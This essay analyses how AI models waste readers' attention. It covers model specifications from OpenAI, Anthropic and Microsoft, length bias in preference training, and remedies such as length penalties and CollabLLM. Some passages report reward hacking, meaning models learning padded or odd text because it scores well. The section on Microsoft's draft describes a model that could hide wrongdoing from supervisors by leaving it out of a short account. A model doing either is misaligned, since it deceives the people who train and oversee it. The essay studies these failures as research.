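Colleagues who receive a memo can't question the assistant that wrote it, so the memo should let them choose how much to read, for example by putting a short summary before sections they can skip. They could have their own assistants condense it, but someone then has to check the result. One Microsoft employee said a co-worker had used AI to summarise the employee's document and then asked the employee whether the summary was correct.

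### Why word count is a poor measure

People don't always spend longer on a page with more text. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared pages of search results with and without an AI summary. The summary added text but no new information, and people who saw one did not spend significantly longer on the page, although the margins of error allow for a difference of up to half a minute. The summaries still changed people's attitudes, an effect that word counts don't measure.

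A better measure would include the time people spend fixing mistakes. Suppose a 100-word answer takes 25 seconds to read but leaves one reader in ten with a misunderstanding that takes an hour to correct. Each reader then spends an average of about six minutes and 25 seconds. If a 300-word answer reduces such misunderstandings to one reader in 50, the average falls to under two and a half minutes, even though the answer takes three times as long to read. If the extra 200 words prevent no misunderstandings, they only add 50 seconds of reading, and an assistant can't tell which case applies by counting words.

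### Which tasks and readers gain

People gain most when they want a specific fact and can easily check the answer. Allu and Kagan's participants did as well with chat as with menus when they wanted a specific artist, venue or team, and the losses came mainly from people who were still exploring. People can also safely use a summary to decide whether a long report is relevant, provided they read the original before relying on its details.

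Students and people who advise others have more to lose from relying on a summary, because they need to understand how the facts fit together. So do people in unusual circumstances, since the exception that applies to them may be the first thing cut from it. An assistant can help by asking about their situation or pointing them to a particular passage in the original.

People who receive work from many others, such as team leads, reviewers and software maintainers, are the most likely to lose time. Summaries can reduce how much they read, but they still have to check the work because they are responsible for what they approve. As with the reports to curl, the sender's assistant can save them more time by checking the work before it goes out. It can also note what it has verified and what still needs a person's judgement, even though this makes the document slightly longer.

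## What published specifications ask of models

A developer's instructions partly determine whether an assistant shortens a memo or checks a report before anyone sends it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document about how their models should behave. This section examines whether these documents protect the attention of users and other readers, limit how much text a model can use to persuade people, and address small demands on attention that add up across many conversations.

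Three requests show what the documents would mean in practice:

1. A user asks a two-sentence question, such as the one about the fan oven, and the assistant could answer with two pages.
2. A user asks for 500 differently worded letters to a regulator. At 300 words each, an expensive model would write them for about $5, and an official would need more than ten hours to read them.
3. A political campaign sets up a chatbot for voters and tells the model to be as persuasive as possible.

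### Rules and judgement

The Model Spec dated 27 October (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top two, root and system. Companies that build on the model can override developer-level instructions, and they or their users can explicitly override user-level ones. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing.

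One root rule in OpenAI's specification forbids the model to adopt any goal that its instructions don't imply, including enforcing morality. The model therefore can't make protecting the public's attention a goal on its own initiative. It may consider what third parties would probably prefer when it interprets an instruction, but if OpenAI has written nothing about readers' time, the model has little guidance.

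Anthropic relies more on judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts the "rules of action" in OpenAI's document with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks OpenAI's October 2026 revision may have widened the difference. A gap in the constitution therefore matters less, because Claude can fill it by reasoning about what a good person would do, but this reliance on judgement also makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict.

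### The user's time

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a default on length headed "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The heading supports both long and short answers, but OpenAI's explanation took users' attention into account, saying that uninformative text wastes the time they spend waiting and reading.

In October 2025, OpenAI used a coding example to explain why it writes defaults. Someone who asks for code might want a detailed explanation or only code that runs. OpenAI thought it impractical for a model to work out which from general principles each time, and said that this would make the model's behaviour less predictable.

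OpenAI reversed direction a year later, retiring most of its detailed style guidance in the version of 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer. The article mentions stronger defaults that OpenAI kept, such as approaching questions objectively, but none about length. The old length default is probably gone, so the model has to infer how much each user wants to read.

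Other parts of the new version should improve that guess. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about the changes, reports that the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. A baker who wanted two pages about fan ovens last week shouldn't get two pages about every recipe. An inferred preference also never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, so a baker who asks for two sentences should get two.

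For the fan-oven question, the old default favoured a short answer, though its call for thoroughness left some room for a long one. The 2026 approach gives no clear guidance on length when the model knows nothing about the user. OpenAI still has to choose a usual length when it trains a model, and lately it has chosen a shorter one. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests developers revisit prompts telling it to be concise. That should save readers time, but OpenAI could reverse it in the next model without changing the Model Spec.

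Mowshowitz objects that some of the sections OpenAI retired as style were not about style, such as those telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Length, unlike the use of bullet points, could also be considered more than a question of style, because an overlong answer can waste four minutes of a reader's time, which bears on what the model owes them.

OpenAI's specification protects the user's attention from needless questions. Before an agent starts a long task, it should agree with the user on what it may do and avoid unnecessary interactions. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

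Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, focuses more on products that capture attention. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is, so that people return because the conversations are good for them. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing and the goals behind their requests, and criticises needless caveats. These passages rule out padding meant to keep people reading. They don't specify how long an honest answer should be, though a model that considered the baker's goal would probably send the two sentences.

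One guideline would close the gap in either document:

> If the user has not indicated a length, give the shortest answer that meets their need, including any warning they should see, and offer more where it would help.

OpenAI could object that it recently removed rules of this kind because it wants more capable models to use judgement. A student or a lonely person may need a longer reply than their question suggests, and a model trained to look for the shortest answer might become curt. A guideline can make an exception for people who show signs of wanting to talk, but that doesn't help those who show none.

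### Readers who did not ask

The October 2025 Model Spec comes closest to protecting third parties in its section on side effects, which are consequences of the model's actions beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI's examples include sending emails and editing documents, and the company adds that even generating tokens "may technically consume the user's time and money". The model should favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to both users and non-users.

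An agent breaks this rule if a user asks it to invite three people to a meeting and it emails the whole department. The rule applies much less strongly if the user asks it to email the whole department, because the lost reading time then comes from the task itself. The 500 letters are this second kind of task.

This section was a root rule in 2025, but OpenAI made it a user-level principle in 2026, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That assessment seems right for users' own files and money, which they were always free to risk. It is less convincing for other people's time, because the change lets a sender waive a protection meant for recipients.

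The new version also has material that could help recipients. One of its five values is care, which Newsroom America describes as including attention to "the circumstances of those affected" and to social and professional norms. Cornelißen describes an example in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. OpenAI therefore already expects the model to take a draft's readers into account. The example concerns privacy, but a model that can judge what 40 colleagues should be told can also consider how much they need to read.

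OpenAI has stricter rules about politics, but not all of them apply directly to the model. The company commits not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes", a commitment Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also notes that its usage policies for customers prohibit lobbying and "the generation of political messaging at scale". These rules seem to cover the 500 letters, but the commitment appears in an overview OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, and the usage policies are a separate document.

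The corresponding instruction to the model is narrower. It prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and allows political content for a broad audience. OpenAI also tells the model never to refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it. A model that followed only these instructions might write all 500 letters, and OpenAI might then act against the user's account. The policy on scale also seems to forbid helping a tenants' association with letters from 500 members who each mean what they sign, even though the regulator would learn from those letters how many people care.

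Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harm to people outside the conversation, and to avoid damaging the ways a society debates and governs itself. On that basis, Claude should refuse to invent 500 citizens and would probably help the tenants. A harder case is one person who wants to sign all 500 letters with their own name. The letters wouldn't deceive anyone about who sent them, but they could still crowd out other people's, so Claude would have to use its own judgement.

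Two sentences would cover most of this:

> Do not write messages that make one sender look like many. When a text will go to many readers, tell the user once if a shorter version would serve the purpose, then follow their decision.

The first sentence would have to be above user level, because the users with a reason to override it are the ones it is meant to stop. The objection is that a model can't see who will sign the letters, so honest organisers would have to answer extra questions, which dishonest ones would answer with lies.

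The objection to the second sentence is that reminders take attention too. A 20-word reminder takes about five seconds to read. Cutting the earlier memo in half would save 40 colleagues a combined 100 minutes, so the reminder breaks even if one employee in 1,200 accepts the suggestion. If an email to one person is 100 words too long, about one user in five would have to accept it. The reminder is worth giving for large audiences, but would soon become a nuisance if the model added it to every email.

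### How much a persuader may write

The first Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which a campaign could have overridden with an instruction. The firm limit in the October 2025 version applies to targeted persuasion. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he may vote for one candidate and asks the model to change his view. The model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him, but can offer relevant information and the general arguments for the other candidate. In another example, a user asks for a persuasive speech for a candidate, and the model should write it.

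These rules restrict personal tailoring, which added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, but they do not limit the number of claims. A chatbot could send every voter the same 37 claims without breaking the rule against targeting.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning, which should stop the campaign from setting up its chatbot. But a charity that uses a chatbot to raise money isn't campaigning for office or lobbying, so it could presumably tell the model to be as persuasive as possible. The rules on politics would not limit how many claims the chatbot made.

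The 2026 version adds defaults on human agency, which Newsroom America describes as people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". These defaults could support a limit on how much a model writes, since someone who can't check what they read is in a poor position to choose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. The model can also take one side when asked. If the agency defaults work like the others, an organisation that benefits from overwhelming people could turn them off.

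Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and to help them think for themselves. For the campaign chatbot, this standard rules out lies and false urgency, but it is less clear whether it rules out making 37 accurate claims in 14 minutes. That many claims would bypass people's reasoning only if they overwhelmed people instead of informing them. Researchers haven't settled which happens, so Claude can't reliably apply the standard here.

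A more specific rule would not have to wait for that research:

> When a developer asks you to persuade people, tell them so, make no more claims at a time than they could reasonably check, and give a source for each.

Developers should not be able to override this rule, but that restriction is also the main objection to it. OpenAI says it imposes root rules only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who will use the technology, and it would be hard to show that this one is necessary while it is uncertain why volume persuades people. "Reasonably check" is also vague. A model could comply by making three claims in each of a dozen messages, which would give people time to respond but would barely reduce the total number of claims.

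### Small costs across many conversations

OpenAI already considers the combined effect of a model's behaviour across many conversations, but mainly when the model leaves something out. In the October 2025 version of its specification, OpenAI tells the model not to dodge or sanitise a subject if doing so in many conversations could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". Millions of similar refusals could change what a country discusses, even if each one does little harm. The same reasoning applies to an unnecessary paragraph that a model adds to millions of answers, though OpenAI doesn't apply it to such additions in this passage.

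Anthropic comes closer to a general method. It suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. It also notes that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes compound. Anthropic discusses this method mainly for requests that some people could misuse, but it also works for deciding how long a response should be.

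Suppose 1,000 people ask the fan-oven question, and 50 of them want the two pages. If Claude sends everyone the two pages, they spend about 69 hours reading in total. If it sends everyone the two sentences and the 50 ask for more, the total is about five hours. The other 950 get what they wanted, and the 50 lose a few seconds asking.

A model in a single conversation can't see these totals, but the company that trains it can. The addition should therefore be a commitment by the developer:

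> When we set the usual length of answers, we count the time of everyone who will read them. We do not remove urgent warnings to save that time.

Outsiders would find this hard to verify. Total reading time also falls when answers get worse and people give up on them, so a developer could report progress while serving readers badly. The developer would also have to measure whether people got what they needed.

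### Microsoft's draft

Microsoft published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) describes it in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* as a 37-page draft meant to guide model development from 2027. The code covers the models Microsoft builds itself. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it bars these models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

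Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) quotes the guiding idea as "people matter more than AI". This principle settles conflicts between a person and a machine, but the conflicts over attention are between people. An employee wants to send a long memo, and the colleagues would rather read a short one. A campaign wants to persuade voters, who may want to be left alone. Neither the principle nor the bans that Bishop describes determine who should get their way. They also don't settle the length of the fan-oven answer, the case of the 500 letters or the number of claims a chatbot may make.

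Microsoft's emphasis on human control does give it a separate reason to care about attention. If a model shows all its reasoning but produces 200 pages of it a day, a supervisor with an hour to spare can't read most of it. At 500 words a page, the reasoning would take about seven hours. The supervisor could still shut the model down, but might not notice a reason to do so. Microsoft put its draft out for consultation, in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), and someone who shared this concern could propose:

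> Give the people who oversee your work an account they can check in the time they have, and keep the full record available.

The objection is that a short account lets the model choose what its supervisor sees. A model that had done something wrong could leave that out of the account without technically hiding it, since the full record would still exist. To catch this, the supervisor would need to read parts of the record at random or have separate software search it.

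This addition would protect only supervisors. To protect the baker, the regulator and the voters, Microsoft could use the wording proposed for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the same objections would apply.

### From wording to behaviour

Models may not follow a new sentence in a specification. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the 2026 version of its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but the result shows why developers should test whether models follow an addition. OpenAI can do this with the tests that Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced to measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

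Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that there is little independent guidance on writing model specs. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 version is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example about attention should therefore include a conflict. For instance, an employee might insist on a 1,200-word memo because a manager likes long ones, although the 40 other readers need only the last paragraph. A good answer would move that paragraph to the top, mention the reading time once and keep the rest.

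Testers could check that answer by giving a model several hundred memos for different audiences and counting how often it put the main point first, mentioned the reading time, and followed the employee's decision. They should also include memos in which every paragraph matters, to see whether the model recommends cuts regardless of what they would remove.

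## Why trained models write long answers and how training can change it

Training largely determines how long an assistant's answers usually are, regardless of any guidance on length in its specification. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and on programs that imitate those judgements. Both the people and the programs have tended to favour longer answers regardless of content, a tendency called length bias.

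### How training on preferences works

Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, then improve it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a program that scores answers, until its scores predict the raters' choices.
3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a tuning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

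The second step usually assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the score. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters choose it 73% of the time. In the third step, the algorithm maximises

R − β × drift

Drift measures how far the assistant has moved from the model it started as, and β sets how much that counts. Without this term, the assistant could learn to write strange text that happens to score well.

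Length bias can enter at each step. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may unconsciously take length as a sign of a thorough answer. Raters are also paid to compare answers and don't have to use them, so a wasted minute may bother them less than it would someone who needs the answer for work.

The reward model can then exaggerate a slight preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that raters' choices in three datasets leaned only slightly towards longer answers. But on one dataset, a set of questions that need long answers, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a similar pattern in 4,000 answers scored by a different reward model.

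In the third step, the model can easily score higher by writing more. The tuning algorithm can add its own bias. *R²PO* (2026) explains that GRPO, a common algorithm, spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so each token in a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty. In a test on 100 school maths problems, GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295 and left correct ones at 212.

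### The early evidence

On the long-answer questions, Singhal and colleagues' model wrote 100 tokens on average before RLHF and 230 afterwards. To find out whether the answers had also improved, they compared the scores of answers of similar length. In that comparison, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% for general conversations and 53% for technical questions.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from ordinary RLHF. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though these were longer than the answers trained towards a target length (141 tokens versus 118). The training must therefore have changed more than length in a way that the judges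 liked.

AI judges have a length bias too, which can make a wordy model look better than it is. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues corrected for this in AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. In simplified form, they predicted the judge's choices with

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(q + b × d))

In this formula, q is the model's advantage in quality, d is how much longer its answers are, and b is how strongly length sways the judge. Setting d to zero estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. For example, if a model wins 60% of comparisons and the length term contributes 0.5, its corrected rate is 48%, so it narrowly loses to the baseline. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrected scores were harder to inflate with extra words and closer to the votes on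 Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

### How long answers are now

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites 2025 figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that models' average output on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The output of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was growing fivefold a year. Much of that extra text is probably reasoning that users don't have to read, so these figures overstate how fast the demand on users' attention was growing.

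Borisov and colleagues measured only the text the user sees. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short reply, such as which planet is largest, and counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added facts such as the planet's diameter. Of the 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest typical excess, at 23 characters. GPT-5.2 was ninth with 87, roughly 15 words or four seconds of reading. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be due to chance.

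Models have improved since then, but long answers remain common. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (October 2026) describes models' strong tendency to give exhaustive answers even to narrow requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* called Claude Sonnet 4.5 less verbose than earlier models, but Anthropic warns that the newer Claude Fable 5 may elaborate more than a task needs, for instance by discussing options it won't choose.

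Graders no longer all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave reward models one correct and one incorrect solution to school maths problems. An older model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the wordy one, but only about half the time when it was the concise one. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was wordy. Most of the five AI judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete. A developer should therefore measure its own grader's bias before penalising length, because a penalty would worsen the bias of a grader that already favours short answers.

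### Subtracting a penalty for length

The simplest correction changes the reward to

R′ = R − λ × (tokens ÷ 100)

where λ is the penalty per 100 tokens. Suppose a reward model gives the two-sentence answer about fan ovens, at 40 tokens, a score of 3.0, and the two-page answer, at 1,300 tokens, a score of 4.0. With λ at 0.1, the short answer gets 3.0 − 0.04 = 2.96 and the long one gets 4.0 − 1.3 = 2.7. The penalty reverses the ranking, and the assistant learns to send the two sentences.

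Suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. A 40-token answer scores 3.00. Another answer adds 30 tokens warning people who take blood thinners to ask a doctor first, and scores 3.02, because few raters take blood thinners or think of people who do. With the same penalty, the first answer gets 2.96 and the second gets 2.95, so the assistant learns to leave out the warning. This saves a thousand readers about an hour and a half in total, which is far too little to justify even one serious bleed.

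No value of λ works in both cases, because it has to be above 0.079 to favour the short answer about ovens and below 0.067 to keep the warning. The reward model has undervalued the warning, which a penalty on length can't correct.

One remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is complete. *Preview-Guided Memory* (2026) uses this idea to train software that selects which parts of a long document another model should read. The software earns a bonus for skipping material only if the final answer is correct. For the ibuprofen question, a doctor could list the required warnings, and an answer that lacked one would get no bonus for being short. The developer would need such a list for every subject where an omission could be dangerous.

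Length penalties can also make training unstable. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, training failed on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but AI judges preferred them to answers trained without the penalty only 44% of the time.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious harm from penalizing length. They trained a small Llama model with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using a reward model whose scores cover a much wider range than those in the examples above. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, saving about six seconds of reading. But the share of trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and became a worse guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice scores didn't change, so a developer who checked only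 those would have missed these problems.

None of this happened when λ was zero, so the penalty caused it. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discourages hedging because phrases such as "I'm not certain" add length and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Larger models may lose less accuracy. Still, Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for various biases, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

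### Correcting the preferences or the grader

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the assistant on raters' choices without a separate reward model. It treats an answer as rewarded to the extent that tuning has made it more likely:

s(y) = β × log(probability of y now ÷ probability of y before tuning)

If w is the answer that raters preferred and l is the one they rejected, ordinary DPO minimises

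−log σ(s(w) − s(l))

where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability, as in the formula for raters' choices. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a version that accounts for length. Subtracting α per token from the reward that the assistant is meant to maximise changes the formula to

−log σ(s(w) − s(l) + α × (length of w − length of l))

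The plus sign discourages length because the extra term attributes part of the raters' preference to length, which leaves less for the assistant to learn from. If α is 0.005 and the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer, the term equals 1 and the formula predicts a 73% preference before the assistant has changed, so the choice affects training only a little. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens shorter, the formula predicts 27%, and the choice has about 2.7 times as much influence. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a related method made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

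A developer can also remove length from the reward model's scores:

R′ = R − g × length

This resembles the penalty, except that the developer estimates g from data, as the amount the score tends to rise with each extra token when other features stay the same. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that the relationship may not be a straight line and fits a curve instead. For example, a score might climb quickly over the first 200 tokens and then level off, in which case a single g would correct short answers too little and long ones too much.

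Even correcting for length with a curve can go too far. Lamparth and colleagues retested one published method on five reward models. Across all the answers in one test, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured either longer or shorter ones. A complete answer often has to be longer than an incomplete one, so removing all of length's effect on the score also removes some of what raters correctly valued.

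Removing the influence of length sometimes leaves a reward model with little ability to predict which answers raters prefer. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the long-answer questions, the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Adjusting that model's scores with a formula could not have fixed it, because it had learned little about quality.

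*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well a model can reconstruct the original request from it, so off-topic padding lowers the score. Answers didn't get noticeably longer in its tests. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) leaves training alone and changes only when the model stops writing. Three small models produced 47.6% fewer tokens, and their answers didn't break off mid-sentence, but a fixed limit could still leave out information the user had requested.

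### Rewarding what readers gain

All these corrections use length as a proxy for effort and a rater's preference as a proxy for benefit. A developer could instead measure effort and benefit directly by giving people answers and recording how long they take, what they learn, or whether they make the right decision.

Dividing the gain by the effort favours answers that are too short. Suppose one answer gives a reader 3 points of understanding in 6 seconds and another gives 9 points in 30 seconds. The first scores higher per second (0.5 against 0.3), but most readers would spend another 24 seconds to learn three times as much. Subtracting the value of the reader's time from the gain avoids this problem. The longer answer then scores higher as long as a second of the reader's time is worth less than a quarter of a point.

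Measuring comprehension takes longer than asking people which answer they prefer, but a large developer could afford it. If reading an answer and taking a short test takes two minutes, and participants earn $15 an hour, 100,000 answers would cost $50,000 in wages. The developer could then train a reward model to predict the test scores. However, scores based on one reader per answer would be noisy, and each test would miss anything its author didn't think to ask about.

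*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to reward more than a single reply. Ordinary RLHF scores each reply separately, which encourages an assistant to guess what the user wants and write a full answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. A model without CollabLLM training writes code that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, without asking whether the user wants this, and the code fails. The CollabLLM model asks about the user's preferences first. A grader that scores only the first reply rates the code higher because it seems more complete.

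Wu and colleagues score a whole conversation by

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The token count includes both what the user reads and what the user writes, and an AI judge rates engagement from 0 to 1. During training, a second language model plays the user and generates several continuations of the conversation, each a few turns long, after a reply. The reply's score is the average reward of those continuations, so a question that saves two rounds of corrections can score higher than a long answer.

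In tests with simulated users, the best version of CollabLLM solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems, up from 11% before training, and used 2,370 tokens per conversation, down from 3,400. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the untrained model and took 10.4% less time, a saving of about three minutes in a typical half-hour session. People took longest with the third assistant, the untrained model with instructions to ask questions, partly because it often asked needless ones.

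This is good evidence that training on whole conversations can save users' time, but the study design probably hid some of the effect, because everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant even if they could have finished sooner. In another test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also asked more needless questions. It answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. The time this takes from users who ask clear questions would offset some of the time saved for users who ask vague ones.

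*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives each turn of a conversation its own reward, so that training can credit a question that cleared up a misunderstanding. In a maths tutoring example, the first reply got the most credit. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to stop writing when the text is no longer predictable. The person reads routine code they would have written anyway and makes the important design decisions themselves.

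### Simulated users are too easy to please

Training needs far more conversations than a developer could hold with real people, so CollabLLM and most similar projects use a language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators in coding and writing and found a large gap between their behavior and that of real users.

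Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the choice of user simulator matters to people who use the finished assistant. They trained several copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulator, then had 283 people compare the results. A copy trained with an ordinary role-playing model beat the original assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. A copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58% of the time.

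CollabLLM helped real people despite its role-playing simulator, so such training can help. But Suh and colleagues rewarded overall quality, and simulators may be even less suitable for measuring attention. A language model takes in a 2,000-word answer at once and doesn't skim, get bored or miss a warning in the ninth paragraph. A better simulator would have human limits, like the one in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), which models a reader with limited time and memory who decides what to look at. The researchers compared it with people's eye movements and comprehension, including under time pressure. An AI developer could use such a model to estimate what a hurried reader would take from an answer, and check a sample of the estimates with real people.

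### Short text that is hard to read

An assistant that loses reward for every token can save tokens by dropping articles, inventing abbreviations and joining fragments with arrows. Suppose a 100-word explanation takes 25 seconds to read, and a 40-word shorthand version takes 10 seconds to read and another 40 to decipher. The shorthand version loses less reward because it is 60% shorter, but it takes the reader twice as long to understand.

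Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5 tells developers to keep output short by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, rather than by compressing the writing into fragments or jargon. It also says that readability matters more than concision. A reward based on reading time would favour the same behaviour, because shorthand would lose its advantage if readers had to spend time working out what it meant.

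### When the developer gains from longer use

How a developer makes money can also affect which answers training rewards. A company that charges by the token earns more when answers are longer. One that charges a flat monthly fee saves on computing when answers are short, but it still wants people to come back. If it rewarded its assistant in training for how long people stay or how often they return, the assistant could learn to end every answer with a tempting question.

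CollabLLM's engagement score shows how easily this could happen, even though its designers wanted to save time. The token penalty is capped at 1, so once a conversation reaches that cap, further text adds no penalty, while engagement can still raise the reward. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study did finish sooner, so the score did no visible harm there. A company that wanted to guard against the problem could remove the cap, or ask users the next day whether the conversation was worth their time and train on those answers instead.

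### Readers whom no rater represents

Raters judge an answer as if they had asked for it. When an employee asks for a memo, the rater judges whether it would please the employee, and a long, impressive memo may well do so. The 40 colleagues who will read it have no say in the rating. Better reward models don't solve this, since they only predict the same raters more accurately. CollabLLM doesn't solve it either, because its participants rated their own documents and the study didn't measure how long those documents took anyone else to read.

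In *Write for people*, Boykis (2026) says she can no longer make sense of the descriptions of proposed code changes, now that people generate so many automatically. The person who submits a change may never read its description closely, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of whether it helps the reviewer.

To train for such readers, a developer could pay one group of people to request memos and rate them, and another to read the memos without background and work out what to do. Suppose senders rate a 1,200-word memo 7.0 and a 600-word version 6.5, while recipients do equally well with either. The short version saves 40 colleagues a combined 100 minutes, so it should score higher overall if each minute of a colleague's time counts for more than 0.005 points. Someone has to choose that weight, and the senders who pay for the assistant would probably prefer a lower one.

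Workplaces could supply more realistic data. Software projects, for example, already record how long each change waits, how many questions reviewers ask and how often they send it back. These records are hard to interpret, because a slow review may mean that the change was difficult, and a fast one may mean that nobody read it. Showing different reviewers different descriptions of the same change would control for its difficulty. Adding a harmless deliberate error to some descriptions would help show who had read them closely. Reviewers would have to agree to this, because otherwise they would be monitored secretly.

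The developer should reward recipients' understanding, not their agreement. Rewarding agreement would train the assistant to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that choosing replies for their persuasiveness made some models less accurate.

Even good data from recipients would miss people who are crowded out. If one resident's 9,000 letters keep a councillor from reading another resident's letter, the second resident can't rate the 9,000 because they never see them. A developer could include requests for mass letters in training and have people who run public consultations judge the responses, but these judges would be estimating the loss, because nobody can observe which letter the councillor would have read instead.
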